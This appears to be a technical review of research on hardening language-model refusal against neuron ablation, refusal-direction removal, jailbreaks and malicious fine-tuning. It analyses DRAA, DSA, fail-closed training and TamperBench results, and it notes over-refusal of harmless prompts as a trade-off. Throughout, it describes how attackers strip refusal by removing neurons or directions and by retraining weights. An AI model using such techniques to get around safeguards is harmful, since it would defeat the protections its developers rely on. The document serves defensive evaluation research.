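Li and colleagues tried to identify the backup with a double lesion, which removes the original route and then the suspected backup. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, and 313 images containing harmful written instructions. They removed the same set of refusal neurons from the original model and the DRAA version. They also removed what they call high activation-jump neurons, which they believe take over when the route fails.

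| Harmful answers out of 313 | Original model | DRAA |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal route removed | 209 | 81 |
| Suspected backup also removed | 253 | 169 |
| Increase | 44 | 88 |

The number of harmful answers more than doubled in the DRAA version, and Li and colleagues conclude that the extra neurons help the model recover its refusal. But they report no control that removes an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Any additional damage might weaken refusal in a model that has already lost its main route. A good control would match the random neurons to the suspected backup by layer and typical activation, because removing very active neurons does more damage.

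The increase of 88 also looks more important than it is, because the DRAA version had more refusals left to lose. After the first removal, 104 prompts still got no harmful answer from the original model, and the second removal reduced that number by 42 percent. In the DRAA version, 232 prompts still got no harmful answer, and the second removal reduced that number by 38 percent. Relative to the refusals that remained, the suspected backup mattered about equally in both models, so the test gives no sign that DRAA made these neurons more important. They may already have supported refusal in the original model.

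After both removals, the DRAA version still gave no harmful answer to 144 prompts, compared with 60 for the original. Something outside both sets of neurons may support its refusal, or the removals may have left it unable to write usable answers. Li and colleagues do not report removing only the suspected backup, the test that would distinguish a compensating route from relocation.

The experiment also raises a doubt about the main attack. On the same image task, the DRAA version gave only 5 harmful answers when the attack recomputed the neuron scores for each model, compared with 81 when it used the fixed set of neurons. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers directly, and the sets may differ in size. Still, an attack that adapts to the trained model should be harder to withstand than one that doesn't. If the sets were of similar size, the recomputed scores missed many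 of the neurons that refusal depended on, and the main results make DRAA look more robust than it is.

### Spreading refusal over more neurons

DSA has a different theoretical basis, which doesn't require a separate backup. Xie and colleagues treat the refusal margin $r$ as a sum of contributions $c_j$ from individual neurons. Under this approximation, random dropout during training penalises the sum of the squared contributions, which is smaller when more neurons share the work. If an attacker removes any $K$ neurons, the remaining margin is at least

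$$r - \sqrt{K \sum_j c_j^2}$$

Suppose $r$ is 10. If one neuron supplies all of it, the sum of squares is 100 and removing that neuron leaves 0. If 100 neurons each supply 0.1, the sum of squares is 1. Removing 25 of them leaves 7.5, which is above the formula's lower bound of 5.

If all the neurons involved contribute equally, the guaranteed margin is positive only if there are more of them than the attacker removes, which would mean more than 3,700 for the main attack. The calculation assumes that the remaining neurons don't change after the attack, so they succeed because enough of them are left, without taking over from the missing ones. This still fits the definition of a compensating route, but there may be no distinct second route to find. Xie and colleagues say that their theory doesn't guarantee fully independent routes.

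They tested the trained Qwen2.5-7B by attacking it in rounds. After each round, they recomputed the neuron scores on the damaged model and removed the new top-scoring neurons too.

| Neurons removed in total | Harmful answers out of 313 |
|---|---|
| About 3,700 | 9 |
| 7,401 | 38 |
| 10,191 | 39 |

Harmful answers quadrupled in the second round but hardly increased in the third. By then the attacker had removed about 2 percent of the model's MLP neurons, and only 12 percent of prompts got a harmful answer. This is good evidence against relocation to one small group of neurons detectable from the scores, since the attacker should have found and removed such a group in the later rounds.

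It is less clear how much of this comes from DSA's special training. Plain fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement in the first round, and Xie and colleagues do not report its results in later rounds. They also checked the model's general ability and its answers to harmless requests only after the first round, so the later rounds may have done more damage to its writing.

Li and colleagues ran a similar sequence on DRAA, but they show only which neurons they selected by score in each round. They interpret the changing selection as a sign that refusal is repeatedly redistributed. But the selection has to change, because a neuron fixed at zero has the same activation on every prompt and can't score highly again. The same pattern would appear in a model with no compensating route, so the attack success rate after each round is the result that matters.

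In another test, Xie and colleagues kept removing the most important refusal neurons until refusal had deteriorated by a set amount. This took 183 neurons in the original Qwen2.5-7B and 8,004 in the DSA version, nearly 44 times as many. Xie and colleagues don't report that amount, so we can't tell how badly refusal had failed by then.

The figure of 8,004 is also suspiciously close to 8,000, the number of neurons that DSA switches off during training. DSA restores those neurons afterwards, and they may again be among the largest contributors to refusal. An attacker who removed them first would only recreate the conditions under which the model learned to refuse. The first 8,000 removals would then be weak evidence of how widely DSA had spread the new mechanism, and the last few neurons might matter a great deal. Reporting how many of the 8,004 neurons were switched off in training would settle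 this.

### Removing ten refusal directions at once

The fail-closed method gives the clearest result. After removal of all ten directions found in training, attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time against Llama3-8B trained with this method, compared with 97 percent against the control model, whose training had switched off only one direction at a time.

Coalson and Hong take this as evidence that the ten directions compensate for each other. But the refusal that remains after removing all ten must come from somewhere else. The fail-closed model evidently has a compensating route, which this test doesn't locate.

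The test also closely resembles the training, because the tenth round trained the model to refuse with all ten directions switched off. The result therefore mainly confirms that the model still refuses in this condition when the prompts are new. A harder test is to search the finished model for a new direction. Removing one direction found this way raised attack success to 17 percent, which is far below the 93 percent in the original model but much higher than the rate after removing all ten old directions.

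Coalson and Hong also examined what each direction does in three finished models. The table shows how many of the ten directions, when added to harmless prompts, made the model answer fewer than 80 percent of them, and how many made it answer fewer than 10 percent. The last column shows how many directions were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

| Model | Below 80% answered | Below 10% answered | More active on harmful prompts |
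|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 4 | 2 | 7 |

Several directions can therefore cause refusal in each model. That alone doesn't show that they are backups, since the control version of Llama3-8B also had five directions that passed the 80 percent mark.

How the directions respond to jailbreaks is more informative. In Llama3-8B, the first five had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations on harmful prompts, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless ones. GCG reduced these similarities by only 10 to 15 percent. The more fluent prompts of AutoDAN and PAIR reduced them by 53 to 58 percent for the first two directions, but by only 25 to 45 percent for the other three. None of the attacks fully suppressed all five directions, as we would expect if several refusal signals were operating in parallel.

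The last five directions were nearly inactive on every kind of prompt. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds of training may have produced nonlinear refusal mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss. That could also explain why the model still refuses when all ten directions are removed.

There are simpler explanations for the inactivity. The search rewards a direction for causing refusal when added, and a direction might do this even if the model never uses it. Some later directions may also largely repeat earlier ones, because the search accepts a direction of length 1 if as little as 0.00001 of it lies outside those already found. Coalson and Hong removed any overlap before measuring activity, so what was left of such a direction might have had little to do with refusal. The directions may also be a dormant backup, which researchers could test by removing the first five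 and checking whether the last five become active. In the count above, eight directions in Llama3-8B responded more to harmful prompts, so at least three of the last five respond slightly even in the undamaged model.

The fail-closed models also withstood neuron removal better, although their training had switched off only directions. Coalson and Hong removed varying numbers of neurons that were important on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Three of the four original models reached at least 85 percent attack success while losing less than 8 percent in general accuracy. The fail-closed models lost about 19 percent in general accuracy before any of them passed 85 percent attack success.

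Coalson and Hong interpret this as greater redundancy among neurons. Training may instead have moved refusal into neurons that the model also needs for other tasks, so that an attacker can't remove refusal without damaging the model's other abilities. That would be useful protection without being a backup. The attack success rates are also uncertain, because this test classified answers by their opening words and could count a garbled answer as a success.

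### When refusal moves without gaining dimensions

Adversarial training can make a model more robust without giving it a compensating route. Lan and colleagues tracked refusal in Mistral-7B during R2D2, which trains a model against GCG attacks and keeps updating the attacks as the model changes. For comparison, they trained the model with ordinary SFT on conversations.

At five points in training, they computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts for a range of layers and token positions. They then measured how many dimensions these differences occupied together. If $q_i$ is the share of their total squared size that lies along the $i$-th principal direction, the effective rank is

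$$\exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\right)$$

The effective rank is 2 when two directions are equally important, and 1.22 when one has 95 percent of the importance and the other has 5 percent. The measured value stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 throughout both kinds of training, so R2D2 had not added a second direction of comparable size.

R2D2 did change where refusal was easiest to control. Lan and colleagues looked for the direction that most strongly affected refusal-related activations, considering only directions whose removal barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. The table shows the layer of the best direction during R2D2, along with attack success and over-refusal rates in percent. The researchers used the same stored attacks at every step and made new attacks for each version they tested.

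| Training step | Layer of best direction | Success of stored attacks | Success of new GCG attacks | Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 0 | – | 100 |
| 50 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 24 | 0 | – | 100 |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 |

The model was fully robust only while it refused every harmless XSTest prompt. Once it began answering them, attacks started to succeed again, and the best direction moved from a late layer to the first one. Although this resembles relocation, late layers still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their directions had become less suitable for controlling refusal because removing them also disrupted answers to harmless prompts.

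The amount of movement doesn't explain robustness either. At step 500, the main directions had turned by up to 43 degrees from their starting point under R2D2 and by up to 53 degrees under SFT. Stored attacks succeeded 25 percent of the time against the R2D2 model and 58 percent against the SFT model.

The flat effective rank is only moderate evidence that R2D2 created no backup. Averaging over prompts can hide a mechanism that works on only some of them, and the calculation can't detect a nonlinear one. Lan and colleagues also didn't scale the differences to equal length, so a few late layers, where activations tend to be larger, could dominate the result. They describe the measure as a diagnostic, not as a count of independent mechanisms, and they studied one model with one random seed.

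Their removal tests show why attack success alone can't establish a compensating route. When they removed the three main directions at the selected layer at step 500, the success of stored attacks fell from 25 percent to zero, but refusal of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 22.8 to 96.8 percent. The same kind of removal at step 50 left attack success at zero and reduced refusal of harmless prompts from 100 percent to zero, but the damaged model gave only empty or nonsensical answers to a separate set of 60 harmless requests.

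## What the robustness results show and where they stop

In practice, a developer needs to know which attacks the trained model withstands, and may not need to know whether it has a true compensating route. Which attacks it withstands depends on who attacks, how much effort they can put in, and how many harmless requests the model now refuses.

### Robust against which attacker

For a model with parameters $\theta$, let $\mathcal{A}(B)$ be every attack that someone with budget $B$ could carry out. The model is only as robust as its resistance to the best of them:

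$$\mathrm{ASR}_{worst}(\theta, B) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B)} \mathrm{ASR}(a, \theta)$$

No one can try every attack, so a test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. If three attacks succeed 3, 14 and 93 percent of the time, the worst case is at least 93 percent, although the average is 37 percent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) judge a defence by the strongest attacker, who knows how the defence works and has no artificial limit on computing power.

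The same attack can succeed much more often when the attacker has more attempts. Coalson and Hong tested how often an attacker succeeds by resubmitting altered copies of a request. Against the DeepRefusal version of Gemma2-2B, the success rate was 1.3 percent within 1,200 attempts and 8.0 percent within 7,200.

Usefulness matters both for the defended model, which must still answer harmless requests, and for the attacked model, which must still be able to give competent help.

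The main results for DRAA and DSA cover an attacker who has the model's weights and removes about 3,700 MLP neurons, chosen by the two activation scores. That is about 0.7 percent of the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B but 2.8 percent in Llama-3.2-1B, so removing the same number doesn't necessarily do the same damage. Neither paper reports tests of its text models against jailbreak prompts such as GCG or PAIR. The results for Self-Mined Hardness, JPU and DACE cover an attacker who can only write prompts, so their attack success rates aren't directly comparable with those for DRAA and DSA.

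### Damage not used in training

Both papers also test three attacks besides the main one. The first uses gradients to choose which neurons to disrupt, the second adapts a technique for shrinking models by pruning their weights, and the third removes a single refusal direction. The first two are limited to 3,700 neurons, as the main attack is. In all three, the attacker chooses targets separately for each trained model.

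The table combines the results from *Moving the Safety Barrier* and from Xie and colleagues. It shows how many of 313 harmful prompts got a harmful answer.

| Model and attack | Original | Ordinary preference training | SafeNeuron | DRAA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, gradient-based | 238 | 235 | 184 | 145 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, weight pruning | 87 | 64 | 49 | 43 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direction removed | 299 | 295 | 295 | 291 | 289 |
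| Llama-3.2-3B, gradient-based | 305 | 305 | 304 | 152 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weight pruning | 303 | 304 | 303 | 93 | 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, direction removed | 133 | 55 | 113 | 37 | 17 |

DRAA protects only partly against attacks that weren't used in training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gradient-based attack got harmful answers to 46 percent of the prompts, compared with 8 percent for the main attack on the same budget, so how the attacker chooses targets matters a great deal. The model is not robust to the gradient-based attack, although DRAA does have lower counts of harmful answers than the methods Li and colleagues compare it with, and they conclude that it generalises beyond the attacks used in training. Its lead of six prompts over SafeNeuron under weight pruning could also be due to chance.

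DSA does far better against the first two attacks, with at most 15 harmful answers. But the gradient-based attack may be less new to DSA than it seems. Xie and colleagues cite a pruning method by Molchanov and colleagues (2017) for it, which ranks units by a Taylor estimate much like the one DSA uses to choose which neurons to switch off. Li and colleagues instead cite work on latent adversarial training and describe the attack as manipulating representations. The attack is presumably the same in both papers, since they report identical counts for the original models and the earlier methods, but it isn't clear exactly what it does.

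Removing one refusal direction still works almost every time in Qwen2.5-7B. It succeeded on 299 prompts in the original model, 291 in the DRAA version and 289 in the DSA version, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The DSA version gave only 9 harmful answers after losing 3,700 neurons.

In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the direction was less effective to begin with, and both methods helped. The count fell from 133 to 37 with DRAA and to 17 with DSA. Ordinary preference training had already reduced it to 55, achieving about four fifths of DRAA's improvement, so most of the gain in this model may not depend on mined failures or a locked route.

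These counts also depend on how the attacker finds the direction. In Coalson and Hong's experiments, the DeepRefusal version of Gemma2-2B gave no harmful answers when they removed the difference-in-means direction, but the attack success rate was 22 percent when they removed a direction found by gradient descent. A second search might also find a more damaging direction in the two Llama models.

### How many neurons can feed one direction

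It may seem odd that a model can lose thousands of refusal neurons but not one direction. The reason is that neurons don't act on later layers separately. Neuron $j$ adds a fixed vector $v_j$, multiplied by its activation $a_j$, to the residual stream, and later layers read the sum. The strength of the signal along the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is

$$s = \hat{r}^{\top}\sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j a_j\,(\hat{r}^{\top}v_j)$$

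Suppose 10,000 neurons each contribute 0.001 to $s$, so $s$ is 10, and later layers produce a refusal whenever $s$ is above 5. If an attacker removes 3,700 of the neurons, $s$ falls to 6.3 and the model still refuses. Removing the direction reduces $s$ to 0, however many neurons contributed to it.

DSA's theory covers how evenly refusal is spread across neurons, but not whether those neurons all write to the same direction. There is reason to expect that they will. The later layers of a chat model already respond to the old refusal direction, so the remaining neurons can restore refusal quickly by writing to it. Neither DRAA nor DSA blocks that direction during training, so nothing discourages this solution.

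Repetitive refusal openings may add to the problem. DRAA's preferred answers are the model's own refusals, which may be especially repetitive. Labunets found that OLMo-2 1B's refusals opened in far fewer ways than those in the WildJailbreak training data, but doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

Training against neuron removal doesn't always leave this gap. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's models resisted the removal of a refusal direction even though their training had switched off only neurons. So protection sometimes carries over from one kind of damage to another, but a developer has to test for it in each model. An obvious next experiment would be to combine DSA's masks with the removal of refusal directions during training.

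### Models that read images

DRAA's weakest results come from LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model that reads images as well as text. The researchers used two sets of 313 harmful inputs, one with instructions written in the image and one where the image itself is unsafe. The attack removes neurons chosen by both activation scores.

| Test on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | DRAA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, no attack | 267 | 42 | 1 |
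| Written instructions, after attack | 228 | 187 | 20 |
| Unsafe images, no attack | 283 | 14 | 182 |
| Unsafe images, after attack | 243 | 237 | 231 |

With unsafe images, DRAA reduced harmful answers from 283 to 14, but the attack brought them back to 237, almost the same as for the original model. Removing only the neurons with the highest effect sizes raised the count to 30, while removing only those with the highest activation shifts raised it to 247. DRAA evidently trained this model to avoid harmful answers through a mechanism that an attacker can locate from activation shifts alone, which is the weakness DRAA is supposed to fix.

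The mining rule is a likely explanation. DRAA keeps a prompt only if the intact model answers it safely, and the original LLaVA refused only 1.5 percent of the unsafe text prompts in XSTest. A model that refuses so rarely would yield few failure pairs, so DRAA would rely mostly on its 500 ordinary preference pairs. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues do not report how many pairs they mined from LLaVA.

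After training with DRAA, LLaVA gave very few harmful answers to unsafe images, but it still refused only 4.5 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts. A vague but harmless reply counts as safe in the image test but not as a refusal in XSTest, so some of the apparent improvement may come from evasive or uninformative answers.

The attack also reduced the original LLaVA's harmful answers, from 267 to 228 with written instructions. The original model rarely refused, so the attack had little refusal to remove and may mainly have damaged the model's ability to answer. If so, some of the other counts in the table would also be higher with a less damaging attack.

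Both methods worked much better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model that reads images. After the same attack, the original model gave 174 harmful answers to written instructions, compared with 5 with DRAA and 24 with DSA. With unsafe images, the counts were 169, 11 and 10. Li and colleagues do not discuss why their method failed on one model and succeeded on the other, but how well a model refuses before training seems to matter for both methods.

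### When a low score misleads

DSA switches off a set number of neurons during training, and Xie and colleagues varied this number in Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of results show the number of harmful answers out of 313.

| Neurons switched off in training | Main attack | Gradient-based | Weight pruning | Harmless prompts answered (%) | ARC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 85 | 168 | 32.5 | 56.1 |
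| 3,000 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 92.5 | 55.2 |
| 8,000 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 100 | 62.6 |
| 15,000 | 9 | 14 | 31 | 100 | 55.8 |
| 20,000 | 25 | 11 | 18 | 100 | 55.8 |

With 1,000 neurons switched off, the model gave no harmful answers under the main attack, largely because it refused most prompts. It answered only about a third of the harmless ones. It was still vulnerable to other attacks, and weight pruning got harmful answers to 168 prompts, more than half of the total.

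Xie and colleagues point this out, and they chose 8,000 neurons because that version did best overall. However, they justify the choice partly by the results of the gradient-based and weight-pruning attacks, which they also present as attacks the method had not seen. These attacks are therefore not a fully independent test for Qwen2.5-7B. The results for Llama-3.2-3B are more independent, since Xie and colleagues do not report tuning the number of neurons on that model.

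The ARC scores also look odd. The original model scored 59.2 percent and the chosen version 62.6, while every other version scored between 55 and 57. If the number of neurons had a gradual effect, it would be unlikely to produce one isolated peak. Chance variation between training runs could explain it, and repeating each run a few times would show whether 8,000 neurons is the best setting.

The 100 percent answer rate on harmless prompts is also weaker evidence than it seems. All the reported answer rates are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests a test of only 40 prompts. A model that refused 7 percent of such prompts would still have about a 5 percent chance of answering all 40.

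### Refusal of harmless prompts

XSTest gives a better measure of over-refusal for DRAA and DSA because it is larger. It contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. The table shows the percentage of each type that the models refused when no attack was used.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | Qwen2.5-7B, unsafe | Llama-3.2-3B, harmless | Llama-3.2-3B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
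| Original | 4.0 | 76.5 | 3.2 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary preference training | 5.2 | 83.0 | 4.0 | 75.0 |
| SafeNeuron | 7.6 | 88.5 | 5.2 | 76.0 |
| DRAA | 4.8 | 95.0 | 4.0 | 98.5 |
| DSA | 4.8 | 99.5 | 3.6 | 88.5 |

Over-refusal hardly changed with either method. An increase of 0.8 points is two prompts, and the difference between DRAA and DSA in Llama is one prompt. Refusal of unsafe prompts rose by 17 to 27 points. Qwen refused more of these prompts with DSA, while Llama refused more with DRAA.

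The DRAA and DSA papers report different refusal rates on unsafe prompts for SN-Tune, the method that trains only the safety neurons. For Qwen2.5-7B, the DRAA paper gives 91.5 percent and the DSA paper gives 95.0 percent, though both report that SN-Tune refused 36.8 percent of harmless prompts. The higher figure would put SN-Tune level with DRAA, which Li and colleagues describe as having the highest rate. One of the numbers may be a copying error. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because a model that refuses over a third of harmless prompts isn't a serious competitor.

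The results for DRAA and DSA are much better than those for Self-Mined Hardness, but neither paper reports results on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. A model with a stronger tendency to refuse could also refuse those prompts.

### What mining itself adds

DRAA's component test could not isolate the value of mined failures. Another way to estimate their value is to compare DRAA with a model that was trained without them but faced the same attack.

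Xie and colleagues' plainly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B is such a model. After the main attack, that model and two partial versions of DSA each gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers, compared with 26 for DRAA.

The attacks in this comparison are reasonably well matched, since both papers used the same 313 prompts, neuron scores, budget and judge. The training is not as well matched. The table lists the main differences, assuming that the plain version kept DSA's other settings.

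| | DRAA | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | DPO on pairs of answers | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Harmful prompts | Those that passed the mining rule (number not given) | 2,000 drawn at random from 7,427 |
| Other data | 500 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless reasoning questions with answers |
| Weights trained | LoRA adapters, with the refusal route locked | MLP weights, about 75 percent of the model |
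| Passes through the data | Not given | 3 |

The harmful prompts came from the same three collections, which removes one possible explanation for the similar results. The most important difference is probably the number of trained weights. Plain fine-tuning could change billions of parameters, so it may have altered refusal throughout the network without any special incentive. DRAA trained far fewer weights and had much less freedom to do so. If small adapters trained on plain refusals did much worse than 26, mining or locking would explain why training so few weights worked as well as training billions. If they did about as well, most of DRAA's complexity would be unnecessary.

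We also can't place plain fine-tuning exactly within the range, because Xie and colleagues give no separate figure for it. If its figure were 21, it would have beaten DRAA, and if it were 38, it would have done worse by 12 prompts. Even a 12-prompt gap could be due to chance in a test of 313 prompts.

DRAA's large lead over ordinary preference training is not good evidence for mining, because the baseline that Li and colleagues chose was a weak one for this model. Ordinary preference training left 245 harmful answers after the attack, and DRAA left almost nine tenths fewer. But plain fine-tuning, another ordinary method, also left over 200 fewer, and its count was within 12 of DRAA's.

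The other attacks could still show a difference between the methods. Under the gradient-based attack, DRAA gave 145 harmful answers and DSA gave 9, but Xie and colleagues do not report a result for plain fine-tuning. If plain fine-tuning also gave few harmful answers, the number of trained weights would explain most of DSA's advantage over DRAA. If it gave many, switching neurons off during training would have a clearer benefit than the main attack suggests.

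### How independent the evidence is

The two papers share five authors, and neither compares its method with the other's. They report the same counts for the original models and almost all the same figures for earlier methods, so their agreement that these earlier methods are fragile comes from one set of measurements and is not a replication. If the baselines were poorly configured or the attack on them contained a mistake, both papers would overstate their improvement in the same way.

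All nine text models in the main tests have between 1 and 14 billion parameters and date from 2024. Larger and newer models might store refusal differently. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases of several open models and found that how well refusal resists removal depends on the particular models, method and budget, not on generation alone. So a developer can't assume that these results carry over to current models, or that newer safety training has already solved the problem.

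The results also depend on the judge, LLaMA-Guard-3-8B in both papers, even though people reviewed the ambiguous answers. If the final labels were wrong for 5 percent of the prompts, about 16 answers would be mislabeled, more than the 9 recorded for DSA on Qwen2.5-7B. Such errors couldn't explain a fall from 279 to 9, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two good methods.

Automatic judges vary in how closely they agree with human labels. Young summarises a comparison that measured this with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Searching for refusal phrases scored 0.37, the WildGuard classifier 0.61, and language models fine-tuned as judges about 0.81. These figures come from ordinary outputs, and judging may be harder when an attack has damaged a model's writing. Coalson and Hong used a different judge, the HarmBench classifier,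 and warn that its errors could bias their attack success rates.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and designs an attack against it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which examines defences that monitor a model's internal representations, holds that safety claims are credible only if the defence has been tested by such attackers, because other tests systematically overestimate robustness.

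A near-zero attack success rate in a developer's own tests has often been a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including some that train models on known attacks. Developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time. They didn't test DRAA, DSA or the fail-closed method, so their result doesn't show that these methods would fail.

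The attacks that Li and colleagues and Xie and colleagues describe as adaptive recompute the neuron scores on each trained model, but the scoring method, the number of neurons and the kind of damage were all fixed in advance. An attacker who knew that DSA had spread refusal over many neurons would have good reason to look for something those neurons share. The test with a single refusal direction suggests that this makes a large difference, because it raised DSA's harmful answers from 9 to 289 in Qwen2.5-7B.

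The repeated attacks on DSA better approximate what an attacker with a larger budget would do, and harmful answers levelled off after the second round. But an attacker who gained nothing by removing more neurons would normally try another method.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee against unlimited pruning or arbitrary changes to the weights, and suggest that future work test attacks on several compensating routes at once. Xie and colleagues limit their claims to bounded attacks and note that their method works only on the MLP neurons that process language. Their broader claim that DSA has no single point of failure is hard to reconcile with the direction-removal results for Qwen2.5-7B.

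### Retraining the weights

Someone who can download a model can also continue training it. This threat differs from removing neurons or directions, and there are no published results against it for DRAA, DSA or the fail-closed method. The closest evidence comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open models, including versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with ReFAT and LAT.

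StrongREJECT scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is. All 21 models could be made to score above 0.74 while keeping at least 90 percent of their original performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

The condition on performance serves the same purpose as checking a model after removing neurons. Without it, the search for the highest harm score produced a version of Qwen3-8B whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro had fallen from 59 to 18 percent. Counting that model as a successful attack would exaggerate the risk, because it complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make its help dangerous.

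ReFAT and LAT did not lower the scores after tampering. Of the five defences that Hossain and colleagues tested in released models, only two showed even partial improvement. One of them, TAR, trains a model specifically to withstand later fine-tuning and reduced the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Part of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

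Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, including RSN-Tune, a variant of SN-Tune that strengthens selected safety neurons. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, RSN-Tune's average score after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's score. RSN-Tune is the only neuron-based method in the benchmark, and it concentrates safety in selected neurons, whereas DSA spreads it out, so the result is little direct evidence about DSA.

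A further experiment shows how much the budget matters. After Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, it reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a weakened form of retraining. Against full-strength retraining, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence and setting in the experiment. A developer who tested only the weaker attack could honestly have reported that Booster almost eliminated the problem.

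A compensating route may not help much against retraining, for a simple reason. Suppose again that the probability of refusal is $\sigma(a+b)$, where $a$ is the strength of the original route and $b$ that of the backup. Someone who trains the model to comply minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\left(1 - \sigma(a+b)\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \sigma(a+b)$$

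The gradient is the same for both routes, so each training step weakens both by the same amount. A model with one route of strength 4 has to lose 4 before refusal and compliance are equally likely. With two such routes, it has to lose 8 but loses twice as much at each step, so the backup route doubles the strength of refusal without making retraining take longer.

Unlike neuron removal, retraining doesn't require the attacker to find the routes. The gradient reaches every part of the network that affects the answer, including parts that no score or search for directions has identified. Real routes would not all weaken at the same rate. One that depended on weights the model also needs for other tasks might last longer, because destroying it would make the model less capable.
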